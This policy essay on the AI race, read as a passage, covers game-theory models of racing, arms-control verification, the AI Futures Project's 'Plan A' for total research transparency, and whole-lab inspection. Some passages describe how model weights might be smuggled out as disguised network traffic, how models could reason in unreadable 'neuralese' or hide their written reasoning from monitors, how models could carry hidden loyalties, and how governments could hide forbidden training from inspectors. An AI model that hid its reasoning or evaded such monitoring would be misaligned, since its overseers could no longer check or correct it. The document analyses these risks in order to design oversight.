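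Faster news solves that problem but can create another. Each firm would prefer to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when confirmation arrives quickly. When the firms are only moderately confident that their rival is willing to stop at all, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped immediately. A larger improvement restores it. Monitoring that is only fairly good is thus a concern, though less of one for a pause than for a permanent stop, because a firm that has paused can start again if its rival does not follow.

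### Why knowing a rival's capability might be dangerous

These results all concern whether a rival is holding back. Learning how capable the rival is may have a very different effect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI and finds that the danger tends to grow as the teams learn more about one another.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

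A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, so even a weak team can win by taking risks.

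The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs.

| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e for the leader, where Δ is its lead over the second team |

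For example, suppose e is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the follower's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by setting its own just below 0.2. It would then have nearly a 20% chance of success, whereas losing would get it nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, at which point the follower can't beat it even by dropping all precautions. The leader wins, but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

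For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team in that position has no reason to think that it is weak and needs to gamble, or that a rival is close behind. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams also know each other's capabilities, even two very strong teams will take risks when they are evenly matched. Close matches are more common than races in which every team is weak, at least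 when skill matters a lot. But when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, as in the third row, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

Roussel and colleagues mention a related effect, that uncertainty about who is ahead can make a moratorium stable in more situations. But nobody can return the leading AI companies to complete ignorance. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers knew little about their own ability to build advanced AI. Today the companies can test each other's products on the day of release, so they already know roughly where they stand. The realistic question is how much more they should learn about each other's unreleased models.

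### When luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first one wins is:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, the winner is random. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6. If m is infinite, the higher score always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

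This one change can reverse the result. With high enmity (0.9) and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

Cutting corners on safety helps a state only if it changes who wins. When a slight gain in speed could decide the race, two evenly matched states that can see each other's capability both know this, so they cut safety severely. When luck plays a larger part, the same gain achieves much less, and they soon stop thinking it is worth the risk. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. A weak state may still gamble because it doesn't know how far behind it is. If it could see that it was hopelessly behind, it might give up the race and develop the technology safely.

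Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the contest was close, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, began to speed it up. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. The researchers have roughly one case for each combination of openness and distance between rivals, so the cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. South Africa is also a weak argument for secrecy, because secrecy helped it acquire the bomb.

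The researchers expect a race to be more decisive when progress is fast, predictable and built on existing technology. Frontier AI increasingly fits this description, though an unexpected discovery could still change which developers are ahead, as OpenAI's o1 did. Both papers suggest that if the race is as decisive as many participants believe, detailed comparisons of unreleased models would encourage more risk-taking.

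Neither model lets competitors make an agreement and check that others are keeping it. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information could play a different role if they could, because each state could make its own behaviour depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. Their warning is therefore much stronger against the claim that transparency can replace limits than against using transparency to enforce them, since inspectors might confirm that a rival has kept its promise without revealing how far along it is.

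### Safety warnings as news of progress

Even a warning about danger can lead a rival to conclude that it is falling behind. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps outsiders protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced models, so a competitor may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own work.

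Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. If a government paid laboratories to report, it would get more reports, but in Ding's model each report could become more likely to make the rival accelerate. The government might not notice this if it only counted the reports and checked their accuracy.

Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI gave more trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools soon afterwards, but Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether the announcement affected its plans. He has better evidence that AI companies react to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began trying to solve the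 Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If rumours can prompt a company to act, keeping official reports secret will not entirely prevent companies from reacting to their rivals' progress.

In the model, a laboratory's voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall if its only reason to speak is to prevent an accident that would harm it too. Such a laboratory warns people only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the danger from a faster rival. Paying laboratories to report can remove this safeguard, because they might then speak for the money. A confidential channel to a smaller group of defenders can reduce how often public warnings set off a chase.

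### Why states refuse to let inspectors in

It is puzzling that states make so few agreements that would leave both sides better off, if detection can enforce them. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because the access needed to prove compliance would also expose their weaknesses. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect it.

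In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other wants to monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather use what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race. If inspectors need more access to detect cheating than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

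Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring reveals nothing useful except whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With sufficiently good monitoring, a state that breaks the deal gives its rival as much warning as if it had armed without a deal, so it gains no advantage by signing first. In the meantime, the deal saves both sides the cost of arming. For AI, this assumes that a paused developer can resume as quickly as if it had never stopped, which might not be true after a long pause if its researchers had left or it had given up its chips.

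Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the two requirements conflicting. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. His obstruction left other countries unsure that he had disarmed, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

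The conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need more access when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, and they learn more than they should when the activity takes place near other secrets. They can check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might need access to many military bases. AI shares features of both cases, because a big data centre is hard to hide, but the same chips inside it may serve ordinary customers, train the next model and analyse intelligence for the government.

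A government's willingness to take the risk can change. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

### When the inspector can copy what he sees

Someone who inspects a rival's AI laboratory might leave with an algorithm that his own country can start using the next day. The inspection could change the balance between the two countries even if both obeyed every rule. With most weapons, inspectors threaten secrets that sit near what they have come to see, such as the missiles they count at a base, but AI inspectors may have to look at what the two sides are competing to discover.

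In the numerical game, each side gains 2 points from an agreement compared with a mutual race, so a developer should refuse inspectors if it expects to lose secrets worth more than 2 points. A leader has more to lose than a follower, so it might reject an exchange of inspectors on formally equal terms, even if inspections would catch every violation. A follower might favour inspections partly because it hopes to learn from them.

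*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

Sharing discoveries may also change how the follower behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that, between moderately hostile rivals, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A follower that copies the leader's algorithms could therefore catch up and start using the technology, adding to the danger. Between bitter enemies, however, a wide gap may be more dangerous than a narrow one, according to research that Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise.

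Another response is to let inspectors learn as little as possible. Daley calls the aim "filterability", meaning that the information that proves compliance can be separated from everything else, and the inspected side can check what inspectors have collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. Even summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

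Daley expects these problems to reinforce each other. A state that fears leaks will hand over less information, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of leaks. Better AI for analysing the data can make this worse, because it helps extract secrets as well as detect cheating.

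### What rivals should see, through whom and how soon

Transparency is most likely to help when rivals can see each other's conduct without learning each other's methods or exact position in the race. For example, they might learn that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or that an unreleased model remained in its test environment. If they have agreed on a capability ceiling, telling a rival that a model is below it is safer than revealing the model's score, which could show that the two developers are level and prompt the kind of final sprint that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Correcting an exaggerated fear of a rival does require some information about capability. Sharing that information should do the most good when the true gap is wide, or when luck matters enough that a small lead isn't worth much risk.

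Rivals could have an evaluator inspect each company and report only violations, which would reveal much less than a competitor's engineers would learn by inspecting it themselves. However, both sides must trust the evaluator, and each will want some proof that the evaluator has seen everything relevant. Confidential reports to a rival also won't bring public pressure on a reckless company. For that, regulators or the public need to know about the company's safety failures, but not its algorithms.

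Finally, inspectors have to detect a violation while the other side can still respond, and they have less time to do so the faster AI improves. Daley says that a system that discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors would have to see training as it happened, as well as models that companies were using only internally.

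## The proposal to make nearly all AI research public

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes that every frontier developer make almost all of its research public, including its code and experiments, while keeping its model weights secret. The project calls this total research transparency, and wants it to show rivals far more than whether the others are keeping their promises. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

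Plan A is an imagined history of the years up to 2040, written by the AI Futures Project. The group had earlier written *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that ends badly after AI companies automate their own research. When it launched Plan A, the group stressed that the new scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American government follows the group's advice, while other governments do what the group thinks they really would. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

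### Openness joined to a limit

In a July interview that Rodriguez and Cox published for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, Kokotajlo named buying time as the plan's first principle and total research transparency as its second. The plan gains time through an agreement between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move them into data centres that both can audit. They then set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it in both countries at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, they pause and use those systems to work on alignment before going further. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train and sell models under the ceiling.

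The plan calls for openness largely to help governments decide what to restrict and to let everyone see whether companies comply, so it doesn't support the idea that openness could replace limits. A company that published its methods while its rivals kept racing might only help them go faster, but if there were an agreed limit, rivals couldn't use those methods to exceed it without cheating.

People close to the proposal disagree about how much the plan depends on publishing the research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, regards total research transparency as central, because governments would use it to find out what they need to regulate. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, commented beneath *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that it is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that less open arrangements would also fit. His co-author Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes in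 *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), describes the core as verification and "(very strong) transparency". Larsen's and Greenblatt's views are compatible if the two governments need to see almost everything but the public does not.

### Two kinds of data centre and three databases

Under the proposal, all training runs and experiments would take place in research data centres. Separate inference data centres would serve customers and could run only approved models. Technology companies would still own the research centres, but several companies would share each campus. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that every company kept full logs of its work.

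The logs would go into databases with different levels of secrecy:

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal database | Model weights, the models' internal calculations, much of the training data and some training settings | No person, inside or outside the company |
| Transparent internal database | Everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning | People inside the security boundary; outsiders can request parts of it |
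| Transparent public database | A record of everything that enters or leaves, including what researchers do and what the public asks for | Everyone |

Suppose a professor in Brazil wants to know whether a company has found a way to train models on less data. She could ask an AI inside the research centre to search the internal database and write her a short report. The report would leave through a connection that carries only about 1 megabyte a second, so users would bid at auction for space on it. A copy of the report would go into the public database, so the winners could not keep what they got to themselves. The authors expect almost all algorithms to become public this way as soon as someone discovers them.

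Anyone could also buy computing time in the research centres and have the same access as the companies' own researchers. Outsiders could, for instance, run experiments on a half-trained model or follow its progress during training. Neither they nor the companies' staff would see the weights.

### What the outgoing limit protects

A megabyte holds about as much text as a long novel. At one megabyte a second, 86 gigabytes could leave each day, which is plenty for code and reports, but model weights would take longer to send. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes and would need just under 12 days.

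A thief probably couldn't use the connection's full capacity, because other people would be using it too. Anyone could also inspect the public copy of the outgoing data, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary traffic and could send only a fraction of them at a time.

| Size of the model's weights | Time to send at full speed | Time if 1% of traffic is stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
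| 1 terabyte (1 trillion weights at one byte each) | 12 days | 3 years |
| 20 terabytes (10 trillion weights at two bytes each) | 231 days | 63 years |
| 630 terabytes | 20 years | 2,000 years |

Alexander writes that smuggling the weights out over the network would take decades. A thief using all the bandwidth the speed limit allows would need that long only if the model took up several hundred terabytes. Stealing a 20-terabyte model would take decades only if inspectors could confine the thief to a few per cent of the traffic. The speed limit would give inspectors time to notice a theft, but would not by itself prevent one.

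The limit also leaves other routes open. Companies must send finished weights to the inference centres over a much faster connection, so guards would have to protect that connection another way. A competitor could still train a copy on the answers a model gives customers. A short but dangerous text, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would pass through in a fraction of a second, so somebody would have to recognise it by its content.

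### Three more secretive alternatives

The authors also considered arrangements that would reveal less. With filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors. Finished weights could leave the site for the inference centres, and the auditors could publish reports after both governments had removed sensitive details. The researchers could also go home, and the authors expect most leaks of algorithms to happen this way, because researchers can remember them. Depending on how much the governments removed from the reports, the public could learn nearly as much as under total research transparency or almost nothing.

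Algorithmic security would stop these leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off nearly all communication. Even a report could contain hidden stolen weights, so the outside world might receive only an occasional yes-or-no signal. Governments would have too little information to check the auditors' decisions and would have to trust them. Probably few leading researchers would agree to live like this for years.

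A ban on AI research that needs large amounts of compute would avoid the choice between openness and secrecy. Inspectors would check for large experiments but would not need to see any algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours a similar ban, and in the scenario the two countries halt such research for about six months in 2029. The authors consider a long ban a serious option but doubt that governments would keep to it. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nate Soares of the same institute doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks a ban "has a shot". He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, though he says that trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a ban.

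### The estimated leak to covert projects

Covert projects could use whatever the research centres published, so the team has tried to estimate how much total research transparency would help them. It assumes that half of future progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from the compute that goes into training. It guesses that 67% of the progress in algorithms and data would leak, along with 10% of the model weights, which hold what the compute has produced. The share of all progress that leaks is then:

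(0.5 × 67%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 38.5%

The team gives this as 38%. The same calculation for the more secretive arrangements gives lower figures:

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | All progress leaked | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
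| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

All of these numbers are the authors' judgements. They call the estimates for algorithms very rough, and say they are not security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are. One of the authors' tables labels the 67% as the share defended, which must be a slip, because total research transparency would then leak less than algorithmic security. The 10% presumably means a chance of theft or an average over many models, since a tenth of one model's weights would be useless.

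The total depends heavily on the assumption that progress is half algorithms and half compute. If algorithms and data provided only a fifth of progress, total research transparency would leak about 21%; if they provided four-fifths, about 56%. This is why Plan A would have regulators steer companies towards bigger training runs, which need data centres that can be guarded, and away from cleverer methods, which can't be made secret again once they are known.

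By the team's figures, choosing total over filtered transparency leaks another 14% of progress and gives the public another 50% of the information that matters for safety. The team thinks this is a good trade because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Someone more worried about covert projects could accept every number in the table and still prefer filtered transparency.

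### Better-informed rules

Under the agreement, officials would have to make subtle technical judgements about which capabilities were too dangerous for now, whether to allow a new model design, and whether a line of research helped safety more than it sped up AI. If the research is secret, the only experts who know the latest facts work for the regulated companies. Officials could show it to rival companies, which would be glad to point out each other's mistakes, but all of them might resist rules that bind the whole industry. Publishing the research would let academics, nonprofits and judges examine the same evidence.

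One member of the team thinks these decisions matter more than the length of the slowdown. He puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year version of Plan A well, 50% if they cap compute for ten years with no exception for safety research, and 20% if they do not slow down at all. These are guesses, and the 95% assumes that officials make good use of what they learn.

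Cotra's experience at METR strengthens the argument. She helped to run an assessment of the risk that AI companies might lose control of their models, and had to explain in advance why each piece of information was relevant, which ruled out open questions such as how a company trains its models. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had told them. When a wider group saw the material, it raised a set of considerations that the team had not thought of. With total research transparency, that discussion could have started on the first day.

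She also thinks open research would make rules easier to enforce, because regulators would not have to foresee every loophole. Many companies say they try not to put too much pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, since the model might learn to hide its reasoning. "Too much" is hard to define in a treaty, but if competitors could watch the training, they could complain as soon as a company violated the spirit of the rule. Someone planning to cheat would also find it harder to predict what the whole world might look for in the logs than to outwit a few overworked auditors.

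Better evidence doesn't settle who decides what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job as a person does. This would be very valuable, but it would undermine pre-release safety tests, because the model could acquire new abilities after release. Everyone learns of the breakthrough quickly. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The American president phones Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

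The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, who likes the idea of public knowledge about training, objects that this is only half a deal (*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 2026). International agreements usually include a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization's rules do, so that the stronger side doesn't win every argument by making threats. Plan A has no such procedure, although it would give each country the means to cripple the other's AI. New American data centres would be in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the neighbouring power could easily attack them if the deal collapsed. 1a3orn suggests that this arrangement could lead to regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

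Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He maintains that openness and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even if governments had to work everything else out case by case. That may be true once the agreement exists, but 1a3orn also questions whether anyone would sign it. A government would reasonably want to know how it could keep its data centres if it lost a dispute.

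### Less reward for secret advances

The proposal's main example of how shared discoveries would weaken the race concerns the written reasoning that today's models produce before they answer. People can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Models might become more capable if they reasoned in long strings of numbers that no person could read, a method researchers call "neuralese". Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but each company fears that a competitor will give it up first.

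If all research were public, a company could avoid developing neuralese, knowing that it would see any serious attempt by a rival. But if only government auditors could see the research, each company would again have an incentive to develop neuralese in case its rivals were doing so. A company that had already invested in it might even try to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safe.

Racing would still bring some rewards. The first company to use a method would have a head start while others learned it. Some advances are also hard to copy even when they are public, such as huge collections of training tasks or software fitted closely to a company's own chips. Most training data would stay in the opaque database, so companies might compete over data instead of algorithms. Some incentives to improve AI would also survive, since many researchers enjoy making it more capable and better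 methods would enlarge the market for every company.

Publication might also speed up the field. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post observed that most great advances in AI came from researchers who shared their ideas, including those at Google who published the transformer. Sharing reduces the reward for each discovery but lets everyone build on it. Which effect would be larger is unclear, but Plan A does not depend on it, because regulators would also limit algorithmic progress directly.

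Without those limits, openness could be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, competitors take the greatest risks when they are evenly matched and know it. Publishing every method would tend to make them evenly matched, and publishing every experiment would let them see this. The model assumes that the winner gets the whole prize, which would be less true if discoveries spread immediately. But a country with more chips could still hope to win, and a ceiling enforced by both sides would do more than openness to stop it from trying.

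### More people working on safety

In 2026, only a small fraction of the people who could do alignment research have access to the newest models and the latest evidence about them. Others work with weaker models at universities, nonprofits or companies further behind. Under Plan A, any of them could rent compute and study a frontier model during its training. This is probably the least controversial of the proposal's benefits. Academics would still need money for the compute, and the public would need some protection from people who used the same access to look for dangerous abilities.

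Making nearly all AI research public would give companies less reason to pay for safety research. A company that discovered a better way to control its models would have to share it with competitors, just as it would have to share a way to make them more capable. The proposal therefore calls for large government subsidies for alignment research. It also suggests temporary patents on safety techniques, which would let the inventor deploy more capable models than its competitors for a while. The patents would restore the incentive, but they would do so by offering companies a lead over their rivals, which the rest of the plan tries to make less valuable.

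The authors admit that openness could also discourage embarrassing research. A company that tests its model for deceit would have to publish whatever it found, so it might prefer experiments that make it look careful. In a filtered system, only auditors and a few other companies would see the bad results. Under total research transparency, outsiders could run the experiments a company avoided, which should limit the damage, but only if they thought of those experiments themselves.

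### Who gains power

The proposal is motivated by a fear that whoever controls the best AI will control much of the economy, and perhaps the government. Open research would help more companies in more countries reach the frontier. It would also make it harder to build a model with secret loyalties, meaning a hidden disposition to serve its maker or a government instead of its user. If every step of training left a public record, investigators could find out where such a loyalty came from.

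Even if nearly all AI research were public, people could not read most of the training data and would have to rely on AIs to check it, as Larsen acknowledged in the discussion beneath *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. One commenter there would rather have a model's weights than its code and data, because researchers already have a fair number of methods for looking inside a finished model. Another pointed out that trial-and-error training can produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the code. Experiments on the model would help with both the unread data and the hard-to-predict behaviour, but they may not reveal a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

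The proposal would still bar companies from publishing the weights of frontier models. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards with little compute, whereas someone who has only the code needs a great deal of compute to train a new model. This argument holds as long as compute remains scarce and well guarded.

The proposal might give the state too much power. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that the worst horrors of the past came from governments more often than from commerce, and that a system for monitoring data centres could become a tool of repression. The AI Futures Project answered that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that Plan A would let the public and other countries see the same things. But permanently monitoring every data centre would give the government more power than looking into one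 when it has a particular reason. Publishing how companies train their models also would not stop officials from reading what citizens ask those models.

1a3orn worries about this. Plan A would let some AI services keep no record of their customers' requests, but it would cap their compute. 1a3orn reports the caps as the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for services that keep no records, 100 million for those that keep some, and 100 billion for those that keep full records. If the world used all of this capacity, services that keep full records would account for 99.9% of it. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse if one company or country ended up with all the best AI. His first answer is more reassuring, because it means the agreement could include stronger privacy from the start without weakening the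 plan much.

### Lost property and a surrendered lead

Total research transparency would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets. Krier objected that it would weaken property rights and damage the incentive to make new discoveries. The AI Futures Project called the loss of that incentive "a feature, not a bug", because it wants algorithms to improve more slowly. It also conceded that company profits would fall dramatically in the short run, but argued that an uncontrolled race would probably kill everyone in the long run.

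This reply will not satisfy someone who doubts that superintelligence is near. The paper accepts that companies might have a legal claim to compensation. It also suggests a milder version, in which companies publish their methods but hold patents on them for a time. Patents would protect more of the companies' property, but they would restore some of the reward for being first.

Krier added that the public would gain less than the authors hoped, because algorithms have become less important relative to compute since about 2018. If he is right, covert projects would gain less too, and the 38% estimate is too high.

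The United States would also give up much of its lead over China, and the authors expect leading companies and much of the executive branch to oppose the idea for this reason. The authors think the lead is worth less than it seems, because a country that uses it to race to superintelligence may lose control of what it builds. They want several countries to have frontier AI, so that no one country or company can dominate the rest. An American president who shares their estimate of the danger might agree, but one who thinks AI is dangerous mainly in Chinese hands would see the proposal as helping a rival.

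China would also have to agree. Alexander thinks an enforced tie would suit China, since it is behind. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz expects China to accept equality but not a deal that preserves American superiority. Publishing everyone's algorithms would help meet that demand, but Mowshowitz doubts that the United States could grant equality without getting a lot in return. 1a3orn thinks China may see no need for a deal, because the American lead is only about eight months and China is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. Kokotajlo answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This is plausible, but the two governments may never both be worried enough about falling behind to sign at the same time.

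### Ideas that nobody can take back

The team would address the danger from covert projects by keeping those projects small and algorithmic progress slow. A hidden project with only a tiny share of the world's chips may not be able to catch up, even if it knows the published methods. The agreement would need ways to find hidden chips, and openness about research would do little to help find them.

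A good enough algorithm could defeat this defence. The commenter who brought up the transformer also warned that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. By the time regulators agreed on a ban, people worldwide would have copies. The commenter would make it a crime to spread advanced AI research and allow only vetted researchers to see it.

In the discussion on the AI Futures Project's launch post, Kokotajlo objected that such restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both learned of the algorithm in secret, either government could run it without the other's knowledge, so secrecy would make the agreement no safer from the two countries most able to cheat. Secrecy would still keep the algorithm from terrorists and most other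 states, at least for a while.

The seriousness of this objection depends on whether such an algorithm exists and how soon anyone could find it. If most advances work only with enormous amounts of compute, as the proposal predicts, publication is a manageable risk. If that prediction is wrong, making research secret again would not correct the mistake. A cautious government might therefore begin with filtered transparency and open it up later if the leaks turned out to be harmless.

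### Cotra's doubts about feasibility

Cotra would like to see total research transparency but thinks the world will most likely have to settle for less. Total transparency would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their secrets, and the US government to willingly give up part of its lead. She expects a more limited system in which independent assessors examine companies on the public's behalf, and METR is trying to work out how to run one. She thinks such a system could achieve a great deal, especially if assessors worked inside the companies. But the public would be less sure than under total transparency whether it could trust the AI systems that governments and armies may soon depend on.

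A commenter on the authors' reply to Krier was more pessimistic, predicting that AI companies would use their influence over governments to obstruct or evade the rules. Larsen agreed that filtered transparency would be easier to achieve, but thinks total research transparency is viable if enough people push for it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he loved the plan's push for more transparency and wider access, though he disagreed with other parts of it. We can't infer from his praise whether OpenAI would publish its algorithms.

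In an interview recorded by Lawfare on 3 August, Kokotajlo regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States makes a deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come earlier, because there is domestic demand for it and China would be more likely to join something that already worked. But an American law forcing companies to publish everything would give China their algorithms before it had promised anything in return. The American stage of the plan would therefore have to rely on inspectors and assessors who could see the research without publishing it.

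## Inspectors, chip counts and data-centre monitoring

Two governments that distrust each other could send inspectors into each other's laboratories, count each other's chips and monitor what the chips are doing, all without publishing any research. They would need to combine these methods, because inspectors in a known laboratory cannot see a secret one, and a chip count does not show what the chips are computing.

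### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes whole-lab inspection, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety suggested. The United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's leading AI companies. Inspectors would walk around offices and data centres, examine equipment and question employees. They could also read, but not change, messages, work logs, code and records of how the company used its chips. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security does.

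Most of the records inspectors would need already exist. Companies save logs of their experiments, and according to AI Frontiers, most companies also record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records, and could use AI agents to search them for possible violations.

With this access, they could check quite detailed rules:

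- **A ban on autonomous AI research.** Inspectors would start with the jobs using the most compute and find out whether their purpose was to make AI more capable. They could also limit how long agents work unsupervised and make sure that no AI starts a training run or approves a release.
- **A limit on post-training.** Inspectors would measure how much a model improved during post-training and forbid its release if it had improved too much. They could also see which skills the training data was meant to teach, and allow only some, such as medicine or resistance to misuse.
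- **Restrictions on data centres.** Inspectors could confirm that a site was able to run models but not train them, or that its emergency shutdown worked.

Sceptics say that governments will accept monitoring only if it protects their secrets, and that the devices for this are not ready. A state that holds a chip might extract its secret keys, or corrupt its memory with a laser, to make a forbidden training run look innocent. AI Frontiers replies that governments don't need such devices if inspectors can look directly. It compares hiding a training run from resident inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the control tower noticing.

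That comparison is too generous if the government is helping the company cheat. The government could keep the forbidden work off the company's ordinary systems, and employees might be too frightened to tell a foreign inspector about it. The inspectors would also have far too much to read, especially if AI agents did most of the research. AI Frontiers suggests that they might search the records with the company's own agents, but the company controls those agents. Its other suggestion, an outside AI that the inspectors trust, is much better.

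### Whether lost secrets would change little

AI Frontiers concedes that inspectors would learn trade secrets but argues that rivals can already get most of them. Foreign governments can learn from published papers and staff who change jobs, bribe or coerce employees, hack networks, or plant spyware in hardware. A country that raced ahead would therefore lose its secrets anyway, and its rival would soon have equally good algorithms.

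This is partly right about today's companies, but leaks are slow and incomplete. DeepSeek needed four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. A Chinese inspector at OpenAI could have read the code before the model came out and asked the engineers why it worked, which few thieves can do.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If inspections saved that company four months, the United States would lose most of its lead.

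Inspectors would also learn about more than algorithms. An inspector who could read a company's internal messages and code might find security weaknesses that would help his government steal the model weights, and might see what the company was doing for its own country's armed forces. The argument that trade secrets leak anyway does not address either risk, although a company could keep some of its military work in a separate place under separate rules.

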